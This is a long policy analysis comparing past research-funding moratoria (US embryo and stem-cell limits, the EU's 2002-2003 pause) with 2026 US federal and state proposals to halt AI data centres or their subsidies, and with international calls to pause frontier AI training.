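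An expiry condition is hard to write for a moratorium based on this argument. Cook-Deegan contrasts fetal research with recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms. Scientists voluntarily paused some of that work in 1974 for fear that a dangerous organism might escape. Researchers could test how likely this was, and NIH relaxed its rules as the results came in. No experiment could show whether an embryo has the moral status of a person. A spokesman for the Catholic bishops, who had testified before several of the federal panels, later complained in an article for the anti-abortion Lozier Institute that the panels' moral premises differed from those of the administrations they advised. If so, a panel's report was unlikely to end the dispute.

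People who think frontier AI could kill everyone might also make the complicity argument. It would apply even if private investors replaced all the money the government withdrew, because it concerns who takes part in the training rather than how much training happens. But most objections to frontier training are about danger, and evidence that developers could control their systems would at least partly answer them. Making the end of a moratorium depend on evidence is therefore more workable for AI than it was for embryo research, though people who object to replacing human beings at all would probably not accept that condition.

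### What the 2001 policy did to American research

Bush's policy gave researchers an unusually good chance to measure the effect of a funding limit, because it was unexpected, applied to one young field and had a clear date. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used it in *Growing Stem Cells* to estimate how far American research on human embryonic stem cells fell short of what it would otherwise have been.

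They started with the field's main papers from 1998 to 2000, as listed in a 2001 NIH report. Any later study building on those discoveries would almost certainly cite at least one of these papers, so counting new citations by year and country gave a rough measure of who was continuing the work.

As a comparison group, the team chose the main papers of the same years on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. This was another exciting new field of biology, but the policy did not affect it. A simple count before and after 2001 would have been misleading, because citations to an important paper change with age and science was becoming more international anyway. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected field from the change in the affected one.

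As an example with invented numbers, suppose American citations to the RNA papers doubled after 2001, while those to the stem-cell papers rose by only 30%. Without the policy, stem-cell citations should also have doubled, so they reached 65% of the expected level (1.3 ÷ 2). The estimated shortfall is 35%, even though the field grew.

The estimated shortfall in American output was 35% to 40%. Most of it occurred between 2001 and 2003, and output recovered relative to other countries between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, while those at less prestigious ones recovered less fully. The shortfall was also smaller for papers written with foreign colleagues than for purely American ones.

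Citations are a noisy measure, as Furman and colleagues acknowledge, and their method would miss a new line of research that did not build on the early papers. The method also cannot fully separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty before it, since Bush put NIH's stem-cell applications on hold soon after taking office. The comparison with RNA interference should at least remove the effect of events that disrupted science in general, such as the September 2001 attacks.

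Bush's 2001 policy provided the first federal grants for human embryonic stem-cell research, so the result should not be read as the effect of withdrawing public money. American researchers lost the broader funding they had been expecting and the freedom to use it on new lines. Most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, which made them less useful for therapy. Scientists who wanted to use newer lines had to raise private money, and those who also held federal grants had to keep the two sets of work in separate laboratories. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources away from other things.

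### Who replaced the money

Private donors and companies responded first. Geron continued to support Thomson's work, Harvard began raising money from philanthropists, and several institutions received pledges of more than $10 million each. Furman and colleagues found no precise total but judged that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the policy. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion piece in The Scientist, claimed that Bush's restrictions had increased stem-cell funding worldwide by mobilising states, industry and philanthropists.

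California offers the best support for that claim. In November 2004 its voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in bonds for stem-cell research over about ten years and created a state institute to distribute the money. Supporters campaigned on the need to make up for the federal limits. The planned spending of about $300 million a year was more than twelve times the roughly $24 million that the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, and more than three times the $88 million it spent in 2008. This comparison favours California because the institute could also pay for buildings and other kinds of stem-cell research. Even so, the state planned to spend far more than the federal government was withholding.

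Lawsuits held up California's bonds until 2007, and the institute approved its first research grants, as opposed to training grants, that February. Other states also had delays. New Jersey, the first state to distribute research funds, did so only in December 2005, more than four years after Bush's announcement. Most of the national recovery happened before California was funding research on any scale, so the state's money explains little of it. Elite universities with rich donors and foreign partners had found other ways to continue their research.

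The delay in finding private money matters less for a moratorium on frontier AI training than it did for stem cells, because private money already funds this training. Losing public support would barely affect the largest companies. University researchers who depend on publicly funded computers would have to find donors, industrial partners or computing time abroad. The stem-cell experience suggests that the most prestigious departments would be much better at this than the rest.

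## The European Union's dated pause on stem-cell funding, 2002 to 2003

On 30 September 2002 the European Union paused funding for most new research on human embryos and embryonic stem cells until its governments agreed on detailed rules. The governments set themselves a deadline of 31 December 2003 but failed to agree, so the pause ended on that date. The European Commission then judged projects one at a time. For years after the pause, it still refused to pay for the most disputed step, destroying embryos to obtain new cells.

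### Fifteen countries and one research budget

The EU's then 15 member states jointly funded the Sixth Framework Programme, a research programme of about €17.5 billion for 2002 to 2006, but their laws on embryo research differed sharply. The table shows the position in March 2003, as described in the European Commission's *Report on Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2003). Surplus embryos are those left over from fertility treatment.

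| Taking stem cells from surplus embryos | Member states |
|---|---|
| Allowed under conditions | Finland, Greece, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| Prohibited, but researchers could import existing cell lines under conditions | Germany |
| Prohibited | Austria, Denmark, France, Ireland, Spain (except from non-viable embryos) |
| No specific law | Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal |

Under the programme's rules, nobody could use EU money for a type of research in a country that prohibited it. This protected Irish law in Ireland, but Irish taxpayers would still help pay for embryo research in Sweden. The complicity argument therefore divided governments as well as citizens. Italy wanted the programme to exclude any embryo research "directly or indirectly involving the destruction of the embryo".

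The European Parliament and the Council jointly adopted the overall programme in June 2002. The more detailed "specific programmes" needed only the Council's approval, after consultation with Parliament. Habeck's *EU settles stem cell research row* reports that, before the Council voted on these, Ireland, Italy, Germany and Austria refused to support EU funding for stem-cell research, and the dispute threatened to block the launch of the whole programme.

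Many members of Parliament, by contrast, opposed the embargo the Council had already put on the funding in July. Times Higher Education's *Crisis looms over embargo on embryonic stem cell research* (2002) reported that they accused the Council of violating the agreement the two institutions had just made. The Danish minister, whose country was chairing the Council, replied that the EU still intended to finance this research in the long run. According to CORDIS's *Embargo on embryonic stem cell research threatens institutional crisis, say MEPs*, he told them the delay would give the Council time to work out the rules.

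### The compromise of September 2002

The specific programme that the Council adopted on 30 September permanently excluded three kinds of research from funding: cloning to produce a child, making heritable changes to human genes, and creating embryos for research. The EU could still fund other embryo research, including taking stem cells from surplus embryos. Italy voted against the programme.

The pause was in a separate statement for the minutes. The Council of the European Union's *2550th Council meeting* (2003) later described this statement as a "political declaration". The Commission, which selects projects for funding, promised not to propose any that used human embryos or embryonic stem cells until the detailed rules existed. It made an exception for "banked or isolated human embryonic stem cells in culture", so researchers could still get EU money to study existing cell lines. Unlike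 President Bush's 2001 policy, the exception had no cut-off date. As worded, it would have covered a line that a Swedish laboratory derived in 2003 with Swedish money.

The statement also included a timetable. The Commission would report on the science and the law in spring 2003, hold a seminar and then propose rules. The Council and the Commission would do their utmost to finish by December.

The ministers did not say what would happen if they missed the deadline. The Commission was to hold back "during that period" and also "pending establishment of the detailed implementing provisions". If no rules existed at the end of 2003, the first phrase implied that the pause would end and the second that it would continue. Germany and Austria would have gained most from the second interpretation, but they seem to have accepted the first. In their own statement, they asked for a funding ban on everything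 except existing cells "even after the end of the moratorium in December 2003".

It was also legally easier to end the pause than to extend it. The programme already permitted the funding, so it could start without any new measure. Governments that wanted to prolong the pause would have needed a new agreement.

### Fifteen months of deliberation

The Commission mostly kept to the timetable. It published its report on 3 April 2003 and held the seminar on 24 April. The report's main scientific conclusion was that it was too early to know whether embryonic or adult stem cells would prove more useful. The report also noted that many scientists, including some who worked on adult cells, wanted both kinds of research to continue.

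On 9 July the Commission proposed its rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending decision 2002/834/EC on the specific programme* (2003) would have allowed EU money for deriving new cell lines from surplus embryos if, among other conditions:

- fertility patients had created the embryos before 27 June 2002, when Parliament and the Council adopted the overall programme
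- the donors had given written consent and received no payment
- the research had particularly important aims, and no alternative method, such as the use of adult cells or existing lines, would be sufficient

The cut-off date applied to embryos rather than cell lines, so laboratories could have kept deriving new lines from embryos that were already frozen, but nobody could have created more embryos to supply an EU project. The Commission pointed out that surplus embryos were going to be destroyed anyway, and it expected joint European projects to use fewer of them by avoiding duplication. Neither point was likely to persuade someone who regards an embryo as a person, since doctors may not perform lethal experiments on patients who are about to die.

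On 4 November, Parliament's industry and research committee approved a looser version, without the cut-off date or the requirement to rule out alternatives, by 28 votes to 22 with 2 abstentions, as Liese recorded in *Report on the proposal for a Council decision amending decision 2002/834/EC* (2003). The committee thought cut-off dates would arbitrarily prevent future research. On 19 November the full Parliament backed funding by 300 votes to 210, with 19 abstentions, according to Times Higher Education (2003). Its opinion did not bind the Council.

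Peter Liese, the German member who had steered the proposal through Parliament, was disappointed by the vote. CORDIS's *EU funded embryonic stem cell research secures Parliament's backing* quotes him calling it a "pyrrhic victory" for supporters of the research. He argued, correctly, that neither Germany nor the other critical governments could accept the text.

### The deadlock of December 2003

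To adopt the rules, the Council needed a qualified majority, then 62 of 87 votes, which were divided among member countries roughly by population. Countries with a total of 26 votes could therefore block the rules. In late November Germany, Italy, Portugal and Austria, which together had 29 votes, came out against the Commission's proposal.

Italy, by then chairing the Council, called a special meeting for 3 December to consider its own text. Under this text, the EU would not fund the derivation of new lines, and researchers could use EU money only on lines created before the day of the meeting. Spain and Luxembourg joined the four objectors in supporting it, according to Agence Europe's *Council fails to adopt ethical framework for research into stem cells* (2003). Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were among those that found it unacceptable. The cut-off was a practical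 problem for Belgian and French teams, which needed about two more years to establish their own lines.

Those five governments had 35 votes, enough to block the Italian text. The Commission also rejected it, and under the EU treaty ministers could adopt an amendment over the Commission's objection only by unanimous vote. Each side could therefore block the other's rules, but doing so would not extend the pause.

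Letizia Moratti, the Italian minister chairing the Council, told reporters that it was "now up to the European Commission to decide", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Council washes its hands of embryonic stem cell research debate* (2003). Philippe Busquin, the research commissioner, confirmed that the moratorium would end on 31 December and the Commission would then consider projects case by case.

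### Case-by-case review

A project had to pass several reviews. Independent scientists first assessed the proposal and whether it needed embryonic stem cells. A separate panel then reviewed its ethics, checking where the cells came from, whether the applicants had taken account of national rules on consent, how they would protect donors' personal data, and whether anyone had received a financial inducement. Ethics committees or authorities in the countries concerned also had to approve the work. A project that used the cells in four countries had at least five ethical reviews, one for each country and one for the EU.

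Finally, the Commission submitted the project to a committee of member-state officials. By Busquin's account, the rules favoured funding, because governments needed a qualified majority to stop a project that the Commission supported. But the Commission stated in a memo, reprinted by Times Higher Education as *How does the European Commission deal with ethical issues* (2005), that it funded no project without the committee's favourable opinion, so in practice it had given up the advantage it gained from the deadlock.

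Funding started slowly. By April 2005 only two projects had an embryonic stem-cell component, worth about €500,000 in total, and the committee had just approved a third. The final number was 18, less than 3% of the projects in the programme's health section, according to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Recommendations on the ethical review of hESC FP7 research projects* (2007). The 18 projects received about €122 million, but most of them also studied adult or fetal cells, so this figure greatly overstates the spending on embryonic ones. Only one, ESTOOLS, worked entirely on embryonic stem cells, and it received €12 million to compare 52 existing lines from around the world.

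The review does not seem to have rejected anything at its later stages. The ethics group counted 18 such proposals that reached the EU's ethical review, and 18 were funded. Janez Potočnik, Busquin's successor, said in 2007 that member states had approved every project submitted to them, according to CORDIS's *Potocnik calls for improvements to ethical procedure for stem cell research*. Scientists may have avoided proposing anything likely to fail, or the reviewers may have asked for changes instead of refusing.

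Germany and Italy opposed the funding in the Council, but the ethics group's list of partners shows German institutions in 16 of the 18 projects and Italian ones in 12. Some of these institutions may have worked only on the parts that did not involve embryonic cells.

### What the deadline achieved

Supporters of the research could argue that the deadline prevented an indefinite block. This is convincing given that the 2014 gain-of-function pause and the American halt on IVF funding had no expiry date. The EU's halt ended on the day its governments had set. In the meantime, the compromise let the rest of a €17.5 billion programme begin.

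The case that the deadline forced a decision is weaker, because it produced a report, a proposal and a special meeting but no agreement. The governments that wanted funding had little reason to accept Italy's restrictions in December when the programme would permit the research in January anyway. The objectors had more reason to compromise, and the Commission's July proposal offered them a cut-off date and strict conditions. But a deadline puts less pressure on people with a moral objection than on people negotiating over money. The objectors refused, probably because voting for the text would have meant approving something they considered gravely wrong, while being overruled would not.

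Opponents could object that the EU resumed a contested activity without the agreement it had promised to seek, and that Commission officials, rather than elected ministers, then decided what to fund. The objection has some force, particularly because the governments had considered the matter important enough to need detailed rules. But the funding had more democratic support than a longer halt did. Parliament and the Council had adopted a programme that permitted the funding, and Parliament had then voted for it by a clear margin. The governments opposed to it were a minority, though large enough to block new rules.

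Another problem with both arguments is that less changed on 1 January 2004 than they imply. The pause had always exempted existing cell lines, and the Commission continued to limit its support to cells derived outside the EU-funded project. In the 2005 memo it promised not to fund the derivation of new lines "as long as there is no decision on ethical criteria". It therefore treated the most disputed research as if the pause were still in force. Germany and Austria got most of what they had asked for in 2002, except a cut-off date. Without one, laboratories could derive new lines with national or private money and then use them in EU projects.

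This arrangement became lasting policy. In July 2006 the Council approved the research programme for 2007 to 2013, after the Commission declared that it would "continue with the current practice" and propose no project that destroyed human embryos. By then several more countries, including France and Spain, had legalised the derivation of stem cells from surplus embryos, but the EU still did not fund it. From 2007 to 2013 the EU spent €156.7 million on 27 health projects that used embryonic stem cells, according to Science's *E.U. Commission rejects plea to block stem cell research funding*.

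The EU could make a similar distinction for frontier AI, between paying for a training run and paying for work on a model that someone else has already trained. Governments with opposed views tolerated that distinction in stem-cell funding for at least a decade, though it would not satisfy people who object to any complicity in frontier training.

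## US measures to pause AI data centres or their subsidies

A bill in the US Congress would halt construction of AI data centres until new laws protected the public from AI, and it has no expiry date. Several states have instead stopped granting tax exemptions to new data centres, in Arizona's case for three years. The state measures are closer to a moratorium on public funding because companies can still build at their own expense. Neither approach applies only to frontier training, since the same data centres also run finished models and do other computing.

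### What the federal bill would stop

Senator Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. The operative sections are the same. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

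- someone uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale"
- it has a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid

Adjacent or connected sites under common control count as one, so a developer could not escape by dividing a campus into 19-megawatt buildings.

A data centre below 20 megawatts could still be covered, because the first test sets no minimum power and the bill does not define "at scale". The second test is easier to apply because an inspector can check the power supply and cooling without knowing what the computers are doing. A conventional rack usually draws less than 10 kilowatts and Nvidia's densest AI racks draw more than 100, so the rack test separates the two fairly well. But it would also cover a large liquid-cooled supercomputer used only for climate research.

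A data centre at the 20-megawatt threshold could power around 13,000 H100s, assuming about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling. By the method used earlier for public machines, these chips could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That is twice the estimate for GPT-4 but probably little more than 1% of the compute used in the largest runs of late 2026.

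From the day the bill became law, the "construction or upgrading" of these centres could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built sites would stop too. It is unclear whether replacing old chips with faster ones would count as an upgrade. The bill has no exemption for government machines, and would apparently halt Solstice, the system planned at Argonne. However, existing centres could keep operating, so a company that already had enough chips could start a new frontier training run the next day.

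### The laws that must come first

The moratorium would last until Congress enacted one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results. The table gives a judgement of how easily anyone could verify each result.

| What the new laws must ensure | Could anyone verify it? |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Yes for the approvals; much harder for the aim that products do not threaten "the future of humanity" |
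| Workers share the economic gains, with policies to prevent job losses from AI | Hard: someone must separate AI's effect on jobs from other causes and decide how much sharing is enough |
| New centres do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills | Partly: regulators can see who pays for a power line, but must estimate what bills would otherwise have been |
| New centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Emissions and water use, yes; read strictly, no large building could comply |
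| Affected communities can approve or reject each centre | Yes, once the law defines the community |
| New centres receive no government subsidy | Mostly: grants and tax exemptions leave records, but cheap land or power is harder to value |
| New centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Yes, from payrolls and labour agreements |

These conditions depend on what Congress enacts, so the moratorium could end before anyone has built a centre under the new rules or learned whether those rules work.

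One of the laws must also expressly end the moratorium. This removes most of the legal uncertainty, because no judge would have to decide whether a weak jobs law had met the second condition. It also leaves the conditions with little legal force, because a later majority in Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. If Congress passed every law on the list but left out the terminating clause, the moratorium would continue.

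The bill has no expiry date, which follows from its sponsors' purpose. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". If the moratorium had an expiry date, opponents of regulation could block every AI law and wait for it to end, as the governments that wanted European stem-cell funding were able to do in 2003. An open-ended moratorium gives companies that want to build a reason to accept regulation.

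But people who want no more data centres would have the opposite incentive, since they could prolong the halt by voting against the laws that would end it. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, calls the bill an open-ended ban in practice and points out how long Congress takes to pass even a budget. The pause on gain-of-function funding supports this objection, since it lasted 38 months even though officials only had to agree on a single policy.

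### Subsidies, reports and exports

The sixth condition in the table deals with public money. A lasting ban on subsidies would follow the temporary halt to construction. It would cover subsidies for building, upgrading or operating any AI data centre completed or upgraded after the halt. The bill does not define a subsidy, but its reporting rules mention federal, state and local ones, so the ban would probably cover state tax exemptions. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a supercomputer that the government buys and owns.

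Other Democrats want to withhold public land. President Trump and his interior secretary have promoted data centres on federal land, partly to get around local opposition. According to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), at least a dozen Democrats have recently proposed or endorsed bills against this. Representative Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced one on 11 November that she said would protect the land for future generations. These bills resemble a moratorium on public funding but seem intended to be permanent.

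The Sanders bill would also require the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. The secretary could use subpoenas and inspections to check this information. Each centre would need a certification that it had used no government subsidies. Many existing centres have used them, and the bill does not specify what would happen to operators who could not honestly certify that they had not. The bill contains no fines or criminal penalties, though the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

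The bill would not require anyone to report what the computers were doing, including the share of computing used for training, the size of the training runs and the results of any safety tests. This gap is surprising because the bill opens with several pages of warnings about AI from industry leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will "wipe us out". Congress could use the reports to write a law on water or wages, but would learn little from them about whether frontier training had become safer.

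The export rules would require the commerce secretary to block computing hardware from going to AI data centres, or to other large-scale AI training or deployment, in any country without laws comparable to those on the list. Taken literally, hardly any country would qualify on the day of enactment, and the United States would not qualify either. The EU could not easily qualify while it was subsidising its gigafactories, which are supposed to use American chips. The sponsors included these rules to address displacement abroad. The rules also have no expiry date, so they would remain in force after the moratorium ended.

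### Sponsors and prospects in December 2026

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version had nine cosponsors when introduced, all Democrats, according to her office (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Heffernan counted 20 by early November in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a very hostile commentary. Neither version appears to have left committee, and both will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January.

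The idea has nevertheless gained support quickly. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was "not on the table" as the House energy committee prepared to vote on data-centre legislation. After the midterms, several House Democrats and members-elect held a press conference to urge passage of a moratorium. *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026) reports that one of them, Chellie Pingree of Maine, is in line to chair the subcommittee that oversees the Interior Department's funding. The subcommittee would be a natural place to attach an appropriations rider against data centres on public land, though Pingree is not reported to have proposed one.

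Some Republicans are also interested in a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Hawley urged his party to pursue one before it lost its majority.

The bill would still struggle to get enough votes. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give Democrats new majorities, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.

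Many Democrats also prefer to make data centres cover their own costs. Saxena (2026) reports in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* that Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine his proposals on electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements into one bill. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for a weaker bill that would only have required state regulators to consider charging large centres for grid upgrades. Senate Democrats then blocked it (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026).

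### State suspensions of tax exemptions

Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. These exemptions are hard to trace to a training run, but a state can easily stop granting new ones because operators usually have to apply.

Georgia's legislature was the first to try to pause a data centre subsidy. HB 1192 of 2024 would have suspended new tax exemption certificates for data centres from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2026 and created a commission to study the industry's energy needs. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed it in May 2024, objecting that the state had extended the exemption to 2031 only two years earlier and that such an abrupt suspension would undermine projects already in development.

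| Measure | What it stops | When it ends | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia HB 1192 (2024) | New certificates | After two years | Vetoed |
| Illinois budget proposal (February 2026) | New exemptions | After two years | Not passed |
| Illinois governor's order (June 2026) | New agreements, from 1 July | No date | Took effect; later status unclear |
| Ohio governor's pause (2026) | New applications | No date; tied to a review | Took effect; later status unclear |
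| Arizona H.B. 4168 (2026) | New applications and renewals | 30 June 2029 | Enacted |

In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on tax breaks for data centres in his February budget address, but the legislature ended its spring session without adopting one. The Democratic speaker of the House said that support among his own members "wasn't even close". Less than a week after the session ended, Pritzker ordered his commerce department to stop processing new agreements, without setting an end date. CBS News' *Gov. JB Pritzker suspends tax breaks for data centers, urges more discussion* quotes him as linking the pause to continued work on a "comprehensive framework", which he wanted legislators to pass in the autumn. It is unclear whether they did.

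Ohio's pause is similar. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, said the state's tax credit authority should stop considering new tax exemptions for data centres "while the full impact of data center growth in Ohio is being reviewed". Companies with approved exemptions keep them, according to TechRadar's *Ohio suspends data center tax breaks after losing $1.5 billion in revenue*.

Of these states, only Arizona has put an end date into law. KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026) explains that the state will accept no new applications from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2029, after which the programme reopens unless the legislature changes the law. Centres that had already qualified keep their exemptions, which last up to ten years. Keeping these exemptions answers the objection that Kemp raised in Georgia, but it means the pause affects revenue much more slowly.

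The three-year limit was a compromise between Governor Katie Hobbs and her fellow Democrats, who wanted to repeal the exemption, and Republicans, who wanted to keep Arizona attractive to data centres. Arizona Globe (2026) reports that Senator John Kavanagh, a Republican, defended the freeze by saying the state should let the industry "develop responsibly". In ABC15's *Why Arizona has frozen state tax breaks for data centers*, Hobbs says the pause gives the state time to work out a new strategy. If the two parties still disagree when the freeze ends in 2029, the exemption will resume by default, as Republicans would prefer.

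Virginia kept its exemption but added a tax on the electricity that data centres use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). Corbley (2026), in *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*, reports that Pennsylvania's legislature passed a repeal in late June, but the article comes from a site devoted to good news and no other report seems to confirm the repeal.

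A few states are pausing construction itself. Texas, under a Republican governor, stopped grid approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more in August 2026, and environmental permits in September. Sources disagree about New York. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* reported in October that Governor Kathy Hochul had announced a one-year moratorium, but American Journal News wrote in November that legislators were still considering a statewide ban.

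In New Mexico, legislators are drafting a pause of perhaps 18 months, and the incoming governor has promised to order one on her first day. When Representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", but she now worries about its popularity. She told KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) that House leaders who had helped bring a huge OpenAI and Oracle campus to the state were joining the effort to dilute it. Her concern applies to any moratorium that ends when the government adopts safeguards, because the people who write the safeguards could end the halt by adopting weak ones.

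### How much revenue the states give up

Forgone revenue is the tax a state would have collected on the exempt purchases. At Arizona's state rate of 5.6%, for example, the forgone revenue on $1 billion of servers is $56 million.

Ohio projected that its tax exemption for data centres would cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year and $142 million in 2026. According to Seattle DJC's *Ohio suspends tax break for data centers as tech firms face pressure* (2026), it cost $554 million in 2024 and nearly $1.6 billion in 2025. Even allowing for the difference between fiscal and calendar years, the 2025 cost was around ten times the projection.

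According to TechRadar, projects with the exemption reported $27.2 billion of investment in Ohio in 2025. Multiplying this by the state's 5.75% sales tax gives $1.56 billion, which may be roughly how officials calculated the forgone revenue. That method assumes companies would have bought the same equipment in Ohio without the exemption. If some had gone elsewhere, the state would have collected less.

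According to a state report, 27 data centres in Illinois received benefits worth more than $983 million from 2020 to 2024, an average of about $36 million each.

Arizona expects to save far less. Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026) cites an estimate from the governor's office of $57 million through 2029. At a 5.6% tax rate, that is the tax on only about $1 billion of equipment, although Hobbs counts 86 facilities planned or under construction in the state. Perhaps officials assumed most of these had already qualified or would apply before the 30 June deadline. Otherwise, the estimate could prove as wrong as Ohio's.

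### Whether exemptions change where firms build

Evidence on whether subsidies change where companies invest is thin, and the best-known estimates differ widely. In 2019, Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. In 2018, the economist Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of business incentives generally and concluded that a typical incentive decides the location of between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it.

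The two figures conflict less than they appear to. A data centre spends far more on equipment relative to wages than most businesses do, and it replaces that equipment every few years, so a sales-tax exemption matters more to it. It can also serve customers from another state. But sites with enough electricity are now so hard to find that companies may accept a tax they would have refused in 2019. Comparing new projects in Arizona and Ohio with those in similar states would provide better evidence.

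Neither estimate measures whether a company would build less overall. If Arizona's freeze sends a data centre to Nevada, the training run still happens. Even if every state ended its exemption, a project would cost about 6% more, judging by the Ohio figures, which is unlikely to stop companies whose spending on AI has been growing much faster than that. The state suspensions make sense as a way to save public money, but they would do very little to slow frontier AI.

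### The case for a pause, and the replies

Electricity bills are the most immediate complaint. CBS News reports that actual and projected demand from data centres added $13 billion to costs over two recent auctions on the power grid that serves northern Illinois and parts of 12 other states. Landsman's approach deals with some of this by charging data centres for the lines and power plants they need, but extra demand can still raise the market price for everyone until new plants open. Lacalle argues that the real cause is a shortage of supply. That is a reason to build more plants, but it does not help people with their bills in the meantime.

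Water is a more local problem. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from Rep. Terri Sewell's office, cites concern about water in her Alabama district as a reason to support the federal bill. A centre that strains a desert aquifer may be harmless beside a large river. Hobbs, whose state has more reason than most to worry about groundwater, says there are places where data centres "make sense". Local permits seem better suited to protecting water supplies than a nationwide halt.

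The two sides' arguments about jobs concern different workers. Sanders fears that AI will replace employees throughout the economy. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, is concerned about the business that a halt would prevent, and warns that a halt would also "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The capacity warning is plausible for a long moratorium, since the bill would prevent companies from upgrading existing centres as well as building new ones.

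The safety argument for a pause is that Congress should have rules for dangerous AI systems before it lets companies expand the means of building them. Critics reply that China would catch up. Lacalle reports that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, but argues that what matters is how fast each country adds more. He writes that China can complete a 100-megawatt facility in less than a year, while the United States takes about two. Still, the US lead is large and China is short of advanced chips, so the United States could probably pause for a year or so without losing its lead. A halt that lasted until Congress had settled the future of work would put that lead at much greater risk.

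The administration has responded by carrying on. UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, predicts that construction will continue and that local measures will mostly not affect existing projects. He may be right, but his prediction does not answer the objections.

The argument that best fits a moratorium is that it gives legislators time to act. Voters plainly want something done. An ABC News poll found that 66% of Americans opposed building more data centres in the country, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But people can oppose a noisy data centre nearby without having a view on frontier training, and legislators could satisfy most of the opposition with rules on bills, water and planning.

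### Why data centres are an imprecise target

The same chips in a data centre can train a model and later run it for customers. Running models already accounts for most demand in Europe, if the industry sources quoted earlier are right. A halt to construction would therefore restrict hospitals and software companies that use AI as well as the laboratories that build it.

A halt on new data centres might restrict customers' use of AI before it slows training. A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between training and customers. If it thinks its next model will decide whether it survives, it may prioritise training and raise prices or limit use. Frontier development would probably still slow eventually, because the largest training runs keep growing and would need new buildings. The delay would depend on how much spare capacity each company had when the halt began, and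 companies with the most chips would be delayed least.

State tax exemptions are even less specific to AI training. Arizona's dates from 2013, before large language models existed, and applies to data centres in general. Suspending it makes servers more expensive for companies that store photographs as well as for those that train frontier models. A state that wanted to withhold support only from frontier training could keep the exemption and attach the contract condition suggested earlier for new subsidies. None of the five state measures in the table appears to do this, probably because voters object to what data centres take from the surrounding area, regardless of what the chips compute.

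## Proposed international limits on AI training and how they would end

The two best-known public appeals to halt frontier AI differ in how the halt would end. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules. They also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, but no major laboratory stopped.

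The institute's statement of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions address people's fears more directly than a six-month limit, which is easy to verify but might have expired without any rules in place for the laboratories. However, the statement does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or which country's public would have to approve.

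### A treaty with no end date

The most detailed attempt to turn such a ban into law is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone.

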